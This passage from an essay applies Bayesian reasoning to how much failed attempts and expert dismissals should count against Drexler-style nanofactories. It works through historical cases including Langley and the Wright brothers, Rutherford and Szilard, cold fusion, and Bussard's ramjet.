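Critics often point out that decades have passed without a nanofactory. How much this matters depends on how likely failure was even if the idea is sound. Let *p* be the probability of the idea before the attempt, and *f* the chance that the attempt would fail even if the idea were sound. If an unsound idea always fails, the probability after a failure is

*pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*)

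Suppose someone thinks a technology has a 50 percent chance of being feasible, then learns that attempts to build it have failed. If only a few people tried, with little money, failure might have been 95 percent likely even if the technology were feasible, so the estimate falls only to about 49 percent. If a serious effort to build a feasible technology had only a 30 percent chance of failing, the estimate falls to about 23 percent.

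Moriarty wrote on Soft Machines that, fifteen years after Eigler's work with xenon, nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step from *Nanosystems*. He added that he did not know of even one group trying to do so. This makes the lack of a demonstration much weaker evidence against the chemistry than it would otherwise be.

A lack of attempts can be evidence against a technology if experts examined the idea and decided it was hopeless. But most of the scientists Moriarty had met at a recent workshop knew little of Drexler's work beyond grey goo, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about its merits.

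What an attempt tested also matters. Poor images would have stopped Moriarty's later project on diamond whether or not the planned reactions worked, so its failure should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the chemistry would work, though it should raise estimates of how long development will take.

Partial successes should be judged the same way. A working nanofactory would require reliable single reactions, but these might be possible even if a factory were not. Suppose someone thought a factory had a 50 percent chance of being possible, and that reliable single reactions had a 70 percent chance of being possible if a factory wasn't. Learning that the reactions work should raise their estimate for the factory to about 59 percent. The 2026 experiments can therefore settle the dispute over single reactions while providing only modest support for a factory.

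In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024), Drexler blames 40 years of disappointing progress on the difficulty of designing proteins, which he says AI has now overcome. In GiveWell's 2015 review, he emphasized the lack of agreement about feasibility and the route to take. Both may have slowed progress. If protein design was the main obstacle, a lack of progress on his protein route will now count more heavily against it, provided that people seriously attempt it. Drexler still expects a long chain of developments, so a few years without much progress would be only weak evidence against the route.

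### Flight, atomic energy and cold fusion

Experts were famously wrong about heavier-than-air flight. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine's weight grows with the cube of its length, while its wing area grows only with the square. This is correct for machines of the same shape and materials, and it makes large ones harder to fly, but it did not show that a machine carrying one person was already too large. Birds had also shown that something heavier than air could fly, much as cells show that molecular machines can work.

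Samuel Langley, who headed the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department to build an airplane. It crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on December 8. An observer who had given human flight a 50 percent chance, and thought Langley's effort had a 30 percent chance of failing if flight was possible, would then have lowered the estimate to 23 percent. The Wright brothers flew nine days later. The observer would have applied the formula correctly but treated one well-funded design as a thorough test of flight. Langley had given much less attention than the Wrights to how a pilot would control the machine.

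In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, in which machines fired particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of another method. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself and grow.

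Szilard did not know which element would do this. He investigated several candidates without success, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his secret patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons could split uranium. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

Rutherford had ruled out one method and spoken as if he had ruled out all of them. But Szilard's idea depended on an undiscovered fact about nature, so it was not exploratory engineering in Szabo's sense. Giving it a low probability in 1933 would have been reasonable, even though it turned out to work.

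Cold fusion is a contrasting case. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported several watts of excess heat. Ordinary deuterium fusion would release nearly a trillion neutrons per second for each watt, a dangerous dose for anyone nearby, but they detected far too few to account for the heat.

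Many laboratories tried the cold fusion experiment within weeks, and most found nothing convincing. Google later funded a team of about 30 researchers, who reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. These failures are strong evidence against cold fusion because the experiment was fairly cheap and the claimed effect was large. If each of ten laboratories had a 30 percent chance of missing a real effect, and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it only about six times in a million. Mechanosynthesis had been tested far fewer times before 2025.

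The interstellar ramjet, which the physicist Robert Bussard proposed in 1960, is a more direct test of exploratory engineering than cold fusion, because cold fusion began with a reported measurement. The spacecraft would collect thin hydrogen gas from space and fuse it for power, so it would not have to carry fuel. Physicists later calculated that ordinary hydrogen fuses far too slowly, and that the drag from a magnetic scoop would probably exceed the engine's thrust. Bussard used known physics but left out effects large enough to reverse his result.

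People remember the Wright brothers better than Bussard's ramjet, so the cases they remember exaggerate how often dismissed ideas succeed. Suppose experts dismiss 200 ideas and ten of them later work. If people remember all ten successes but only five of the failures, two-thirds of the ideas they remember worked, even though the true success rate was 5 percent. Epoch AI admits that its own examples are selected, and that the record might look much worse if people could see all the failed attempts. The fact that experts once dismissed an idea that worked is therefore almost no evidence that another idea they dismiss will work.

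### How much eminence should count

Smalley once said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, and Drexler later used the remark against him. It resembles Arthur C. Clarke's maxim about distinguished elderly scientists. Smalley's remark is a bad general rule, because scientists are right to reject perpetual motion machines, and most physicists were right to reject cold fusion.

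Expertise does not always carry over to a neighboring field. Fleischmann was a distinguished electrochemist, but his claim concerned nuclear physics. Lord Kelvin, who helped found thermodynamics, wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any aircraft except balloons. Smalley knew a great deal about carbon, but his mistake about water concerned enzymes, which other chemists had studied much more closely.

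An eminent scientist's opinion is still useful to someone who cannot follow the arguments. Suppose such scientists reject 90 percent of unworkable ideas and 30 percent of workable ones. If you thought an idea had a 50 percent chance of being workable, one rejection should lower your estimate to 25 percent. Once the scientist publishes reasons, other people can check them, and the opinion loses much of its weight if the reasons are wrong. This applies to Smalley's argument about fingers, which failed even though he had won a Nobel Prize.

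Some expert knowledge is hard to put into an argument. A chemist who has watched many reactions fail may have a good sense of how likely the next one is to fail, even without a theory that explains why. For this reason, Smalley's suspicion that there were few usable reactions deserved more weight than his proof of impossibility, although he offered no survey to support the suspicion.

Moriarty was closer to the problem because he moved atoms with probe microscopes himself. He correctly expected trouble with unknown tips and with exchanging one tool for another, though CBN's inverted microscope later avoided much of it. His experience helped him predict the difficulties of the existing method, but not whether anyone would find a different one.
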